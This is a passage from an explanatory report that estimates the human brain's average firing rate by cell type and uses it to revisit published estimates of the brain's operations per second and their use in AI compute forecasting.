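Researchers who reuse such data often remove slow-firing neurons, which makes the sample even less suitable for estimating an average. *Curved geometry of collective neural activity across the mouse brain* (2026) selects regions by their number of units above 0.5 Hz, and 26.5% of the units above that rate are multi-unit activity. *Sparse-View Interpretable 3D Animal Behavior Representations for Neural Encoding and Decoding* (2026) excludes neurons below 5 Hz. In the earlier log-normal example, a 5 Hz cutoff would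 keep only 1.6% of the cells and raise the average from 0.62 to about 10 Hz.

Human recordings have similar problems. *MTL neurons phase-lock to human hippocampal theta* reports rates for 1,854 units in patients who were navigating a virtual environment. The rates were log-normally distributed, so the median and the middle half of each sample imply a mean:

| Region | Median | Middle half of units | Implied mean |
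|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | 1.6 Hz | 0.6–4.7 Hz | 5.1 Hz |
| Entorhinal cortex | 2.3 Hz | 1.0–5.5 Hz | 5.1 Hz |
| Amygdala | 1.5 Hz | 0.6–3.7 Hz | 3.7 Hz |
| Parahippocampal gyrus | 2.2 Hz | 0.8–4.5 Hz | 5.0 Hz |
| Superior temporal gyrus | 3.4 Hz | 1.4–8.6 Hz | 8.4 Hz |
| Orbitofrontal cortex | 2.0 Hz | 0.9–4.9 Hz | 4.4 Hz |

The implied mean rates for the superior temporal gyrus and orbitofrontal cortex are two to four times the highest average that the energy supply seems to allow for the whole cortex. These areas could be unusually active, but the sample also includes multi-unit activity and probably misses many quiet cells.

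Recordings are more useful for estimating the rate of one cell type in one place. For example, *Multiscale model of primary motor cortex circuits* cites measurements from mouse motor cortex with a median of 0.3 Hz for pyramidal cells in the upper layers. In the deeper layer 5, the medians from three experiments ranged from 1.7 to 7.6 Hz. Such rates can be combined into a whole-brain average if each is weighted by the number of cells it represents.

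### Adding up the cell types

The average spike rate per neuron is the sum of each cell type's count times its firing rate, divided by the brain's 86 billion neurons. Lennie cites estimates that pyramidal cells make up 85% to 90% of cortical neurons, and the table uses 85%.

| Cell type | Number | Rate (low / middle / high) | Contribution to the average (low / middle / high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortical pyramidal cells | 13.6 billion | 0.1 / 0.5 / 1.5 Hz | 0.02 / 0.08 / 0.24 Hz |
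| Cortical interneurons | 2.4 billion | 1 / 2 / 5 Hz | 0.03 / 0.06 / 0.14 Hz |
| Granule cells | 69 billion | 0.1 / 1 / 3 Hz | 0.08 / 0.80 / 2.41 Hz |
| Purkinje cells | 28 million | 40 / 50 / 100 Hz | 0.013 / 0.016 / 0.033 Hz |
| Rest of the brain | 0.7 billion | 1 / 5 / 20 Hz | 0.01 / 0.04 / 0.16 Hz |
| Whole brain | 86 billion | | 0.15 / 1.0 / 3.0 Hz |

The middle rate for pyramidal cells is slightly above the 0.3 Hz found in sleeping patients, because those recordings came from the upper layers and deeper cells tend to fire faster. Combining the rates for pyramidal cells and interneurons gives cortical averages of 0.24, 0.73 and 2.0 Hz, which are close to the range that the energy budgets allow.

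The rates for the rest of the brain are rough guesses, because firing rates vary widely between neuron types. The basal ganglia alone contain fast output neurons and far more numerous slow ones. Data for many other types are inconsistent. For example, NeuroElectro, a database of neurons' electrical properties, lists spontaneous rates of 15 Hz and 1.1 Hz from two studies of acetylcholine-releasing neurons in the basal nucleus. But these regions have so few neurons that even an average of 20 Hz would add only 0.16 Hz to the whole-brain figure.

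Purkinje cells firing at 50 Hz contribute even less to the average, about 0.016 Hz. The table leaves out the cerebellum's other inhibitory cells, which would add about 0.03 Hz if they were ten times as common as Purkinje cells and fired at 10 Hz.

Granule cells produce about 80% of all spikes in the middle estimate, and their uncertainty accounts for most of the range.

The number of neurons affects the average much less. With the higher counts from tissue slices (109 billion granule cells and about 21 billion cortical neurons), the total number of spikes would rise by half and the number of neurons by about the same proportion, so the average would still be 1.0 Hz.

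### The synapse-weighted average

The synapse-weighted average needs an estimate of how many output synapses each cell type has. For the neocortex, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) gives 1.64 × 10^14 synapses, with an uncertainty of 17%. This is close to the count of 1.5 × 10^14 used earlier. If the whole brain has 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses, as AI Impacts estimates, the earlier count puts 47% to 83% of them in the cortex.

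In the middle case below, the cortex has 70% of the brain's synapses, which implies a whole-brain total of about 2.1 × 10^14. Neurons outside the cortex and cerebellum have 3%, or roughly 9,000 each, and the remaining 27% would give each granule cell about 800. For simplicity, this division treats all synapses in the cortex as coming from cortical neurons.

| Source of the synapses | Share of synapses | Rate (low / middle / high) | Contribution (low / middle / high) |
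|---|---|---|---|
| Cortical neurons | 70% | 0.24 / 0.73 / 2.0 Hz | 0.16 / 0.51 / 1.4 Hz |
| Granule cells | 27% | 0.1 / 1 / 3 Hz | 0.03 / 0.27 / 0.81 Hz |
| Other neurons | 3% | 1 / 5 / 20 Hz | 0.03 / 0.15 / 0.60 Hz |
| Whole brain | 100% | | 0.2 / 0.9 / 2.8 Hz |

Purkinje cells together have too few output synapses to need a separate row. Even if each had 10,000, they would have about 0.13% of the brain's synapses and, firing at 50 Hz, would add less than 0.07 Hz to the synapse-weighted average.

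The division of synapses between the cortex and granule cells has little effect on the middle estimate, because the two have similar middle rates. The average is 0.99 Hz if the cortex has 47% of the synapses and granule cells have 50%, and 0.89 Hz if the cortex has 83% and granule cells have 14%.

The two averages respond very differently when the firing rates change:

| Cortical rate | Granule cell rate | Per-neuron average | Synapse-weighted average |
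|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 Hz | 1 Hz | 1.0 Hz | 0.9 Hz |
| 0.73 Hz | 0.1 Hz | 0.3 Hz | 0.7 Hz |
| 0.73 Hz | 3 Hz | 2.6 Hz | 1.5 Hz |
| 0.24 Hz | 1 Hz | 0.9 Hz | 0.6 Hz |
| 2.0 Hz | 1 Hz | 1.2 Hz | 1.8 Hz |

Raising the assumed firing rate of granule cells from 0.1 to 3 Hz increases the per-neuron average almost tenfold and about doubles the synapse-weighted average. Raising the assumed cortical rate from 0.24 to 2.0 Hz triples the synapse-weighted average and changes the per-neuron average by about a third. Better recordings from granule cells would therefore narrow the per-neuron range most, and a firmer cortical energy limit would do the same for the synapse-weighted range.

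These calculations also assume that, within each group, fast-firing neurons have as many output synapses as slow-firing ones. If they don't, the covariance between synapse count and rate, described earlier, shifts the group's average. Suppose rates are log-normal with σ = 1.5, the standard deviation of synapse counts is half their mean, and the correlation between the two is 0.2. The group's average would then be 29% higher, or 29% lower if the correlation were −0.2. Cortical interneurons may lower the cortical figure in this way, because they fire faster than pyramidal cells but usually have shorter axons.

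An earlier estimate, summed over cell types, was much higher. Martins and colleagues estimated that 4.31 × 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses each second. Dividing this by 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses gives an average of about 13 to 24 Hz. They describe a typical human neuron as firing 5 to 100 times a second, far above the average that the cortex's energy supply can support.

### Which average to use

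The right average depends on the question:

| Question | Average to use | Estimate for the human brain |
|---|---|---|
| How many spikes does the brain produce per second? | Per-neuron average × number of neurons | About 1 Hz per neuron (0.15–3 Hz) |
| How often does a spike arrive at an average synapse? | Synapse-weighted average | About 0.9 Hz (0.2–3 Hz) |
| How much energy do spikes use? | An average weighted by each cell type's energy use per spike | Requires a separate energy budget |
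| How often does a typical neuron fire? | Median rate | Probably well below 1 Hz |

The per-neuron average is appropriate for estimating how much storage a device would need to log every spike in the brain, but estimating operations per second from arriving spikes requires the synapse-weighted average.

Both averages are for a whole day, and the rates at any given moment could be very different. If all human granule cells fired like those recorded in mice, at 0.12 Hz while still and 5.3 Hz while running, the per-neuron average would rise from about 0.3 to 4.4 Hz when a person started to run. The synapse-weighted average would rise less, from about 0.7 to 2.1 Hz. These calculations hold the rates of all other cells constant. They probably exaggerate the change, because the mouse recordings came from a part of the cerebellum involved in movement.

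The typical neuron may be silent much of the time. In mice standing still, 62% of granule cells are silent. If the same share is silent in a person at rest, silent granule cells alone make up about half of the brain's neurons, and the median firing rate is close to zero.

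## How does the average change estimates of the brain's operations per second?

Published estimates of the brain's computation use firing rates from 0.1 to 200 Hz. With the same number of synapses and one operation per spike through a synapse, these rates give 2 × 10^13 to 4 × 10^16 operations per second, a 2,000-fold difference. Recordings and energy budgets support a narrower range of about 0.2 to 3 Hz, which changes the result only about 14-fold.

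At the middle estimate of 0.9 Hz, about 2 × 10^14 spikes arrive at the brain's synapses each second. The number of FLOPs needed to represent each arrival is now more uncertain than the firing rate.

### The rates that published estimates assume

Most estimates multiply a number of synapses by an average firing rate. *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (Merkle 1989) multiplies 10^15 synapses by about 10 impulses per second to get 10^16 synapse operations per second. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998) assumes 100 Hz. Carlsmith collects many other estimates, including those by the engineers Carver Mead and Rahul Sarpeshkar, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the physicist Max Tegmark.

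The last column shows each estimate recalculated with 2 × 10^14 synapses and one operation per spike through a synapse, so that only the average spike rate differs.

| Estimate | Assumed rate | Assumed synapses | Published result, per second | With 2 × 10^14 synapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2020 | 0.1–1 Hz | 10^14–10^15 | 10^13–10^15 spikes through synapses | 2 × 10^13 to 2 × 10^14 |
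| Tegmark, 2017 | 1 Hz | 10^15 | 10^15 FLOPs | 2 × 10^14 |
| Sarpeshkar, 2010 | 5 Hz | 2.4 × 10^14 | At least 10^15 synaptic operations | 1 × 10^15 |
| Merkle, 1989 | 10 Hz | 10^15 | 10^16 synapse operations | 2 × 10^15 |
| Mead, 1990 | 10 Hz | 10^16 | 10^16 complex operations | 2 × 10^15 |
| Martins and colleagues, 2012 | 17.8 Hz | 2.4 × 10^14 | 4.3 × 10^15 spikes through synapses | 3.6 × 10^15 |
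| Bostrom, 1998 | 100 Hz | 5 × 10^14 | 10^17 operations | 2 × 10^16 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 200 per second | 10^14 | 2 × 10^16 calculations | 4 × 10^16 |

Published estimates of the brain's operations per second differ less than the firing rates used to calculate them. Kurzweil's firing rate is 20 times Merkle's, but his estimate is only twice as high because Merkle assumed ten times as many synapses.

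Some results also depend on more than the two factors. Bostrom counted five bits for each signal, which gives 2.5 × 10^17, and rounded the result to 10^17. Carlsmith points out that Mead's figures don't multiply correctly, since 10^16 synapses at 10 Hz would give 10^17 operations per second, not 10^16.

Kurzweil's 200 per second is how often a connection could operate if it never paused, and is probably not meant as an average firing rate. In 1999 Kurzweil described each connection as computing 200 times a second, and in 2005 he used a "reset time" of five milliseconds, which gives the same number.

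Carlsmith considers an average of 100 Hz too high and 10 Hz more plausible, though 10 Hz would require Lennie's energy calculation to be wrong by a factor of 10 to 100.

Nearly all of these estimates count spikes through synapses, so if that approach is wrong, it would make all the estimates that use it wrong. Similar results from several of them are therefore not independent confirmation.

### Merkle's energy calculation

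Merkle also tried to estimate the brain's operations from its energy use, without assuming a firing rate. In an axon insulated with myelin, a spike jumps between gaps in the insulation about one millimetre apart. Merkle treated each gap and the stretch of axon next to it as a capacitor that the spike discharges:

½ × 9 × 10^−13 farads × (0.11 volts)² ≈ 5 × 10^−15 joules per jump

If the brain has 10 watts available for spikes, they can make at most 2 × 10^15 jumps per second. Merkle converted jumps into synapse operations by reasoning that a person can recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds. In that time, the signal can cross at most 100 synapses and travels roughly 100 millimetres. That is about one millimetre, or one jump, per synapse.

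Merkle described the result, 2 × 10^15 synapse operations per second, as only slightly below the 10^16 from the first method. But dividing that result by Merkle's figure of 10^15 synapses gives an average firing rate of at most 2 Hz, a fifth of the rate Merkle had assumed.

The low figure is partly luck. Merkle assumed one synapse per millimetre of axon, whereas Lennie's estimate of 17,500 synapses on 100 millimetres gives 175. Most of that axon has no myelin, so each millimetre uses far more energy than Merkle assumed. Merkle also left out the currents in the receiving neurons, which account for about half of the energy used by a spike in Lennie's budget. These errors shift the result in opposite directions, so the calculation is weak evidence for any particular rate.

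### Adding up cell classes

Martins and colleagues wanted to know how much data a network of tiny robots, one at each synapse, would have to record. They divided neurons into three classes by firing pattern: fast-spiking cells; regular-spiking cells, which fire slowly and adapt to a constant stimulus; and bursting cells, which fire clusters of spikes.

The table shows the shares and rates they used for the cortex. It also shows the average implied by waking rates that they cite from earlier recordings but did not use.

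| Cell class | Share of neurons | Rate used | Contribution to the average | Recorded waking rate | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular-spiking | 54% | 7.5 Hz | 4.05 Hz | 9.4 Hz | 5.08 Hz |
| Bursting | 43% | 30 Hz | 12.90 Hz | 15.0 Hz | 6.45 Hz |
| Fast-spiking | 3% | 50 Hz | 1.50 Hz | 23.7 Hz | 0.71 Hz |
| All | 100% | | 18.5 Hz | | 12.2 Hz |

Multiplying 18.5 Hz by 1.64 × 10^14 synapses gives 3.03 × 10^15 spikes through synapses per second in the cortex. Similar calculations for the other regions bring the total to 4.31 × 10^15, or an average of 17.8 Hz for the whole brain.

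Martins and colleagues used rates for stimulated neurons, taking the middle of the ranges that cells "might achieve", "assuming appropriate stimulation". This suits their purpose, because a recording network has to handle the heaviest traffic, but it makes the result unsuitable as an estimate of ordinary activity. Using recorded waking rates instead lowers the cortical average by a third, to 12.2 Hz, and even that is too high if the recordings favoured active cells.

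Bursting cells contribute 70% of the 18.5 Hz average, which was calculated with bursting cells as 43% of neurons. That share is the top of the published range, which starts at 4%. If 4% of neurons were bursting cells and regular-spiking cells made up the difference, the average would fall to 9.7 Hz.

For the frontal lobe alone, Martins and colleagues used a mix of 5% bursting and 95% regular-spiking cells, which gives an average of 8.6 Hz. Their separate estimates for the parts of the cortex add up to 2.98 × 10^15 spikes through synapses per second, almost the same as their total for the whole cortex. The totals agree because the parts contain more synapses, 2.1 × 10^14 instead of 1.64 × 10^14, which offsets their lower average rate of about 14 Hz.

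The calculation also applies the cortical proportions to the cerebellum. It treats 43% of the cerebellum's neurons as bursting cells that fire at 30 Hz, although nearly all cerebellar neurons are granule cells, which probably average about 1 Hz. This has little effect on the total because Martins and colleagues put only 14% of the brain's synapses in the cerebellum. Using 1 Hz for the cerebellum lowers the total from 4.3 × 10^15 to 3.7 × 10^15.

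The cortical rate of 18.5 Hz is a much bigger problem because the cortex doesn't get enough energy to sustain it. Lennie calculated that at an average of 13 Hz, the human cortex would use more energy than the whole body does. Later work corrected estimates of the energy each spike uses, but even with efficient spikes and half as many synapses per neuron, an average of 18.5 Hz would require more than six times the cortex's energy supply.

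Martins and colleagues also converted their total into an information rate of 5.5 × 10^16 bits per second. A lower firing rate would reduce this figure less than proportionally, because they assume that each spike carries more information when spikes are rarer. In their calculation, a neuron at 50 Hz fires 6.7 times as often as one at 7.5 Hz but transmits only 3.7 times as much information.

### How Carlsmith gets from spikes to FLOP/s

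Carlsmith uses the same basic method as most earlier estimates, but with much lower firing rates and a range for every factor:

| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Average firing rate | 0.1 Hz | 1 Hz |
| Spikes through synapses per second | 10^13 | 10^15 |
| FLOPs per spike through a synapse | 1 | 100 |
| FLOP/s for synaptic transmission | 10^13 | 10^17 |

Recordings in living animals mostly gave firing rates of 0.01 to 10 Hz, and the experts Carlsmith consulted tended to use 1 to 10 Hz. AI Impacts' best guess was 0.1 to 2 Hz. Carlsmith gave the most weight to evidence from the brain's energy use and chose 1 Hz as the upper end of his range, partly because Lennie's estimate of 0.94 Hz relied on assumptions that all lowered the energy needed per spike.

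It is reasonable to trust the energy evidence most for ruling out high rates, because that evidence avoids the bias of electrodes toward active cells. The experts' rates may come from recordings with this bias.

Energy evidence is less useful for setting an exact upper limit. Carlsmith treats 0.94 Hz as an overestimate, but newer budgets allow up to about 2 Hz in the cortex. Lennie's budget doesn't cover granule cells, which could fire at up to about 3 Hz. Raising the upper end of Carlsmith's range from 1 to 3 Hz would increase the highest result from 10^17 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

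However, a high firing rate is hard to combine with a high synapse count. Carlsmith raises this possibility in a note, and the cortical energy budget shows why. With middle values for energy supply and upkeep, neurons with 17,500 synapses each can sustain about 0.62 Hz. For Lennie's 19 billion neurons, that gives:

1.9 × 10^10 × 17,500 × 0.62 ≈ 2.1 × 10^14 spikes through synapses per second

Halving the number of synapses raises the sustainable rate to about 1.0 Hz, so the total number of spikes through synapses falls by only a fifth, to about 1.7 × 10^14 per second. The energy supply therefore limits this total more tightly than it limits the firing rate. Even under the assumptions most favourable to fast firing, which allow 2.7 Hz, the cortex could sustain only about 4.5 × 10^14 per second. Carlsmith's highest value for the whole brain, 10^15, looks difficult to reach.

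The range of 1 to 100 FLOPs reflects how much detail a computer model might need. The single addition described earlier takes one FLOP and wouldn't need high precision. Carlsmith cites estimates that put synaptic strength and membrane voltage at no more than about 7 bits, and so guesses that 8-bit operations would be enough. A standard FLOP uses 32 bits.

A real synapse also changes the receiving neuron's voltage gradually, as channels open and close. Sarpeshkar assigned 40 FLOPs to this response, which lasts about 20 milliseconds. Carlsmith's 100 FLOPs covers those 40 and allows for other details, such as more complex control of random neurotransmitter release.

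Experts disagreed about whether such details matter. Two Carlsmith consulted thought a model could summarise the synapse's changing response or leave it out. Another, Erik De Schutter, considered it an open question whether the brain uses random release in computationally complex ways. The choice between 1 and 100 FLOPs therefore depends on a judgement about which features of a synapse affect what the brain can do, and better measurements of firing rates can't settle it.

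### Redoing the sum by cell type

The synapse-weighted estimates for each cell type can replace a single assumed rate. The table uses the middle division of synapses from the whole-brain calculation, with 1.5 × 10^14 synapses in the cortex.

| Source | Synapses | Rate (low / middle / high) | Spikes through synapses per second, × 10^14 (low / middle / high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortical neurons | 1.5 × 10^14 | 0.24 / 0.73 / 2.0 Hz | 0.36 / 1.1 / 3.0 |
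| Granule cells | 5.8 × 10^13 | 0.1 / 1 / 3 Hz | 0.06 / 0.58 / 1.7 |
| Other neurons | 6.4 × 10^12 | 1 / 5 / 20 Hz | 0.06 / 0.32 / 1.3 |
| Whole brain | 2.1 × 10^14 | 0.2 / 0.9 / 2.8 Hz | 0.5 / 2.0 / 6.0 |

The brain's synaptic transmission needs 5 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 FLOP/s, with a middle value of 2 × 10^14, if each spike through a synapse takes one FLOP. It needs 5 × 10^15 to 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s if each takes 100 FLOPs. The full range lies inside Carlsmith's, mainly because this estimate uses a single synapse count.

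Martins and colleagues' result is about 22 times the middle value. Almost all of the difference comes from firing rates, since their synapse count is only 13% higher.

In the middle estimate, granule cells produce about 80% of the brain's spikes but only 29% of its spikes through synapses. Cortical neurons account for 55% of the spikes through synapses.

In the middle case, using the per-neuron average by mistake would barely change the estimate, because it happens to be close to the synapse-weighted average. The error becomes significant when granule cells fire much more or less often than cortical neurons. The next table keeps the cortical rate at 0.73 Hz and multiplies each average by 2.1 × 10^14 synapses.

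| Granule cell rate | Result with the per-neuron average | Result with the synapse-weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 Hz | 0.6 × 10^14 | 1.5 × 10^14 |
| 1 Hz | 2.1 × 10^14 | 2.0 × 10^14 |
| 3 Hz | 5.6 × 10^14 | 3.2 × 10^14 |

Using the wrong average gives less than half the correct result in the first case and nearly twice the correct result in the last. Using rates from stimulated cells, or treating a synapse's maximum speed as its average, causes a much larger error.

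### How much the firing rate matters beside the other factors

The importance of the firing rate depends on whether its range comes from the published estimates or from the evidence:

| Factor | Range | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Firing rate in published estimates | 0.1–200 Hz | 2,000 |
| Synapse-weighted rate that the evidence supports | 0.2–2.8 Hz | 14 |
| Synapses, by Carlsmith's range | 10^14–10^15 | 10 |
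| Synapses, by AI Impacts' range | 1.8–3.2 × 10^14 | 1.8 |
| FLOPs per spike through a synapse | 1–100 | 100 |

Among published figures, the firing rate is the largest source of disagreement. With the narrower range of firing rates, the number of FLOPs per spike through a synapse matters most. Combining that range with Carlsmith's ranges for the other two factors gives estimates that differ by up to 14,000-fold. Knowing the exact firing rate would reduce this to 1,000-fold, while knowing the exact number of FLOPs per spike would reduce it to 140-fold.

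The three factors are unlikely to all be at their extremes at once. If their errors are independent and each range is equally likely to contain the true value, each factor's share of the overall uncertainty is proportional to the square of its range's width on a logarithmic scale. The FLOPs per spike through a synapse then account for 63% of the uncertainty, the firing rate for 21% and the synapse count for 16%. With AI Impacts' narrower range for synapses, the shares are 74%, 24% and 1%.

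AI Impacts' range may be too narrow. Martins and colleagues found no published count of synapses in the human cerebellum, so they estimated the number largely from rat data. Their figure of 3.35 × 10^13 is a little over half of the 5.8 × 10^13 in the sum by cell type. Using their figure would lower the middle estimate from 2.0 × 10^14 to about 1.8 × 10^14 spikes through synapses per second.

The number of FLOPs per spike through a synapse could also be outside the range of 1 to 100. In 2005 Kurzweil allowed 1,000 calculations per spike, to represent complex interactions in dendrites, and arrived at an upper bound of 10^19 calculations per second. But that bound is high largely because he assumed about 200 events per second at each connection. With his 10^14 connections and an average of 0.9 Hz, the same 1,000 calculations would give 9 × 10^16 calculations per second, which is within Carlsmith's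 range.

### Use in AI forecasting

Forecasters have used estimates of the brain's computation to predict when computers would be powerful enough for human-level AI. Bostrom compared such estimates with the growth of computer hardware as part of an argument for expecting superhuman AI by about 2033. Hans Moravec's *When will computer hardware* (1998) scaled up from the retina instead of using firing rates, and estimated about 10^14 instructions per second.

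If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, assuming an average firing rate of 200 Hz instead of 1 Hz adds about 11.5 years to the forecast of when a given budget will buy a brain's worth of computation. In 2020, Carlsmith noted that a chip costing about $10,000 could perform roughly 10^14 FLOP/s. If the brain has 2 × 10^14 synapses and each spike through a synapse counts as one FLOP, matching a brain that averages 1 Hz would take two of these chips, and matching one that averages 200 Hz would take 400.

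Carlsmith warned that enough hardware doesn't by itself produce a capable AI system, because someone must also create the software. With machine learning, this means training a model, which takes far more computation than running it once. Ajeya Cotra used estimates of the brain's FLOP/s to help forecast when training different kinds of AI system would become feasible.

Evidence from late 2026 suggests that computing power alone is a poor guide to AI progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that the AI company Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 FLOPs. Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress. At one FLOP per spike through a synapse, 10^26 FLOPs equal about 16,000 years of activity in a brain that averages 1 Hz, but 79 years in one that averages 200 Hz. Neither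 comparison shows what a model trained with that much computation can do.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured some of this progress in small-scale tests. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient, a larger change than the 14-fold uncertainty in the brain's firing rate.

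Developers still need a great deal of computing power. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. But forecasters also have to predict how efficiently developers will use that power, and a more accurate estimate of the brain's firing rate can't help them do that.

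## Does counting spikes miss computation in quiet neurons?

Counting spikes through synapses includes the input that quiet neurons receive, but leaves out the calculations that determine whether a neuron fires. A model may have to run these constantly, even for a neuron that almost never fires. With a simple spiking model updated every millisecond, they would take about 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain, roughly five times the 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s for synaptic transmission at one FLOP per arriving spike.

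Experiments in rats have also found that some neurons carry information about a task even though their average firing rate doesn't change during it. But these neurons don't necessarily fire slowly, so the experiments are weaker evidence about quiet neurons than some accounts suggest.

### Why a synapse without a spike might need no operations

Spike-based estimates assume that a synapse needs no operations until a spike arrives. Carlsmith calls this the "sparse FLOPs assumption". It holds in the one-FLOP model, where a spike only adds the synapse's fixed weight to the receiving neuron's voltage.

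The effects of real synapses fade over several milliseconds or longer, but a model doesn't always have to track each synapse separately. In *Simulation of networks of spiking neurons*, Brette, Rudolph and colleagues explain that if the effects of many synapses decay exponentially at the same rate, their sum decays at that rate too. So a program can keep one running total per neuron and add a synapse's weight to it whenever a spike arrives at that synapse.

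Some learning rules also work this way. In *Event-driven eligibility propagation in large sparse networks*, Korcsak-Gorzo, Espinoza Valverde and colleagues (2025) adapted a rule that updated every synapse at every time-step. Their version updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it, calculating the overdue change from stored records. Both versions learned a classification task at a similar rate, and the new one ran on networks of up to 2 million neurons.

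Some hardware can use the same idea. Carlsmith cites the chipmaker Cerebras, which designs chips to skip multiplications by zero because zeros are common in deep learning. Neuromorphic computers, whose circuits imitate neurons, typically calculate only when spikes occur. Hala Point, the largest neuromorphic computer described in the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, or about 1.3% of the human brain's neurons and 0.06% of its synapses.

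### What a time-step estimate counts

Other estimates are based on updating every synapse at fixed intervals, whether or not a spike has arrived. With a time-step of one millisecond, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses need 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, regardless of how often the neurons fire.

The table uses the middle estimate of 2.1 × 10^14 synapses:

| What the estimate counts | Operations or updates per second |
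|---|---|
| Spikes through synapses, at about 0.9 Hz | 2 × 10^14 |
| Every synapse every 10 ms | 2.1 × 10^16 |
| Every synapse every 1 ms | 2.1 × 10^17 |
| Every synapse every 0.1 ms | 2.1 × 10^18 |

The best argument for time-steps is that the running-total shortcut doesn't work for some synapses. Brette and colleagues give the examples of synapses whose response saturates and synapses with NMDA receptors, whose current depends non-linearly on the receiving neuron's voltage.

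But even these synapses may need updates only for a while after each spike. If each needs an update every millisecond for 100 milliseconds after a spike, the total is 2 × 10^16 updates per second, a tenth of the full time-step count. This is equivalent to using the spike-based method with Carlsmith's upper value of 100 FLOPs per spike through a synapse.

It would be harder to avoid simulating a synapse in time-steps if its internal chemistry changed between spikes in ways that a program couldn't calculate later. Carlsmith thinks such processes could raise the estimate, but notes that many of the chemical changes involved in learning take seconds or longer. These slower changes might therefore need far fewer than 1,000 updates per second.

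### Updating neurons by the clock and synapses by events

Many simulations use a mixed scheme, which updates every neuron at each time-step but does work at a synapse only when a spike arrives. Brette and colleagues give the cost of one simulated second as:

cost = (neurons × cost per update ÷ time-step) + (neurons × firing rate × synapses per neuron × cost per spike arrival)

The neurons' own updates cost more than the spikes when:

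cost per update ÷ cost per spike arrival > firing rate × synapses per neuron × time-step

For a firing rate of 1 Hz, 10,000 synapses per neuron and a time step of 0.1 milliseconds, the right-hand side is 1 × 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1. Updating a neuron usually takes more work than adding one synaptic weight, so updating the neurons would probably account for most of the computation.

Across the whole brain, updating 86 billion neurons every millisecond takes 8.6 × 10^13 updates per second, compared with 2 × 10^14 spikes through synapses. The neurons therefore dominate if one update takes more than about 2.3 times as many operations as one spike arrival. Most neuron models exceed that if each arrival takes one FLOP:

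| Neuron model | FLOPs per update | Time-step | FLOP/s for 86 billion neurons | Compared with 2 × 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold unit, as in artificial neural networks | 1 | 10 ms | 9 × 10^12 | 0.04 times |
| Integrate-and-fire, which sums input until it reaches a threshold | 5 | 1 ms | 4 × 10^14 | 2 times |
| Izhikevich model, which reproduces many firing patterns | 13 | 1 ms | 1.1 × 10^15 | 6 times |
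| Hodgkin–Huxley, which models ion channels | 120 | 0.1 ms | 1 × 10^17 | 500 times |

The operation counts come from Carlsmith, who takes most of them from the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich. Carlsmith treats the Izhikevich model as a reasonable default and thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley model is probably more detailed than necessary. His range for these calculations is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, the same as his range for synaptic transmission.

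### A neuron that fires once in ten seconds

If a cortical neuron has 10,000 input synapses and the neurons that send it signals average 0.73 Hz, it receives 7,300 spikes per second. If it fires at 0.1 Hz, it receives 73,000 spikes for every spike it produces. Even if its input neurons also averaged only 0.1 Hz, it would receive 1,000 spikes per second.

A spike-based estimate already includes all of these arrivals, even if the receiving neuron never fires, because it counts them when other neurons send them. It omits the calculation that turns them into a firing decision, Carlsmith's term for whether and when the neuron fires. With a time-step of one millisecond, the model runs this calculation 10,000 times for each spike the neuron fires, and in 9,999 of those the neuron does not fire.

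| Operations per second | Neuron firing at 0.1 Hz | Same neuron firing at 10 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming spikes, at one FLOP each | 7,300 | 7,300 |
| Firing decisions, Izhikevich model | 13,000 | 13,000 |
| Outgoing spikes, at one FLOP per synapse reached | 1,000 | 100,000 |

Raising the neuron's own rate a hundredfold changes only the last row.

### Can a model skip some of these calculations?

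One alternative is to update a neuron only when an input arrives. *Scaling of a large-scale simulation of synchronous slow-wave and asynchronous awake-like activity* (2019) describes a cortical simulation that sorts each neuron's incoming spikes by time and solves the neuron's equations from one spike to the next.

Updating a neuron only when a spike arrives saves little computation if the neuron has thousands of active inputs. Korcsak-Gorzo and colleagues calculate that with 10,000 synapses and an average of 3 Hz, a spike arrives about every 0.03 milliseconds, so the neuron receives input almost continuously even though spikes are rare at each synapse. The example neuron, with 7,300 inputs per second, would need about seven times as many updates as with a one-millisecond clock.

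Granule cells are different because they have so few inputs. In resting mice, they received about 60 excitatory signals per second, so updating them only when one arrives would take about 60 updates per second instead of 1,000. If human granule cells are similar, this would cut the number of neuron updates in the whole brain by about three-quarters. The reduction would be smaller if inhibitory signals also triggered updates.

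Carlsmith describes two other shortcuts. The computer scientist Paul Christiano suggested collecting inputs over several time-steps and then calculating the spikes for the whole period at once. Sarpeshkar's estimate appears to count 1,200 FLOPs for each spike and none between spikes. At 86 billion spikes per second, that comes to 10^14 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the compute needed to run the Hodgkin–Huxley model continuously. But simulating a neuron still requires determining when a spike is due, so at least a small calculation must continue between spikes.

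A more radical option is to replace the individual neurons in a region with a few variables, such as their average firing rate. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe, 2026) reviews models of this kind. They can reproduce large-scale patterns of activity with much less computation than models of individual neurons. However, they leave out the differences between neurons, so they may not be able to perform the same tasks as a brain.

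### Activity in dendrites

Dendrites can produce their own local spikes, which a count of axon spikes leaves out. Carlsmith cites recordings from living animals in which dendrites spiked five times as often as the cell body during deep sleep and ten times as often during exploration. A neuron with a quiet axon could therefore have fairly active dendrites, although researchers don't know how much this activity matters for behaviour.

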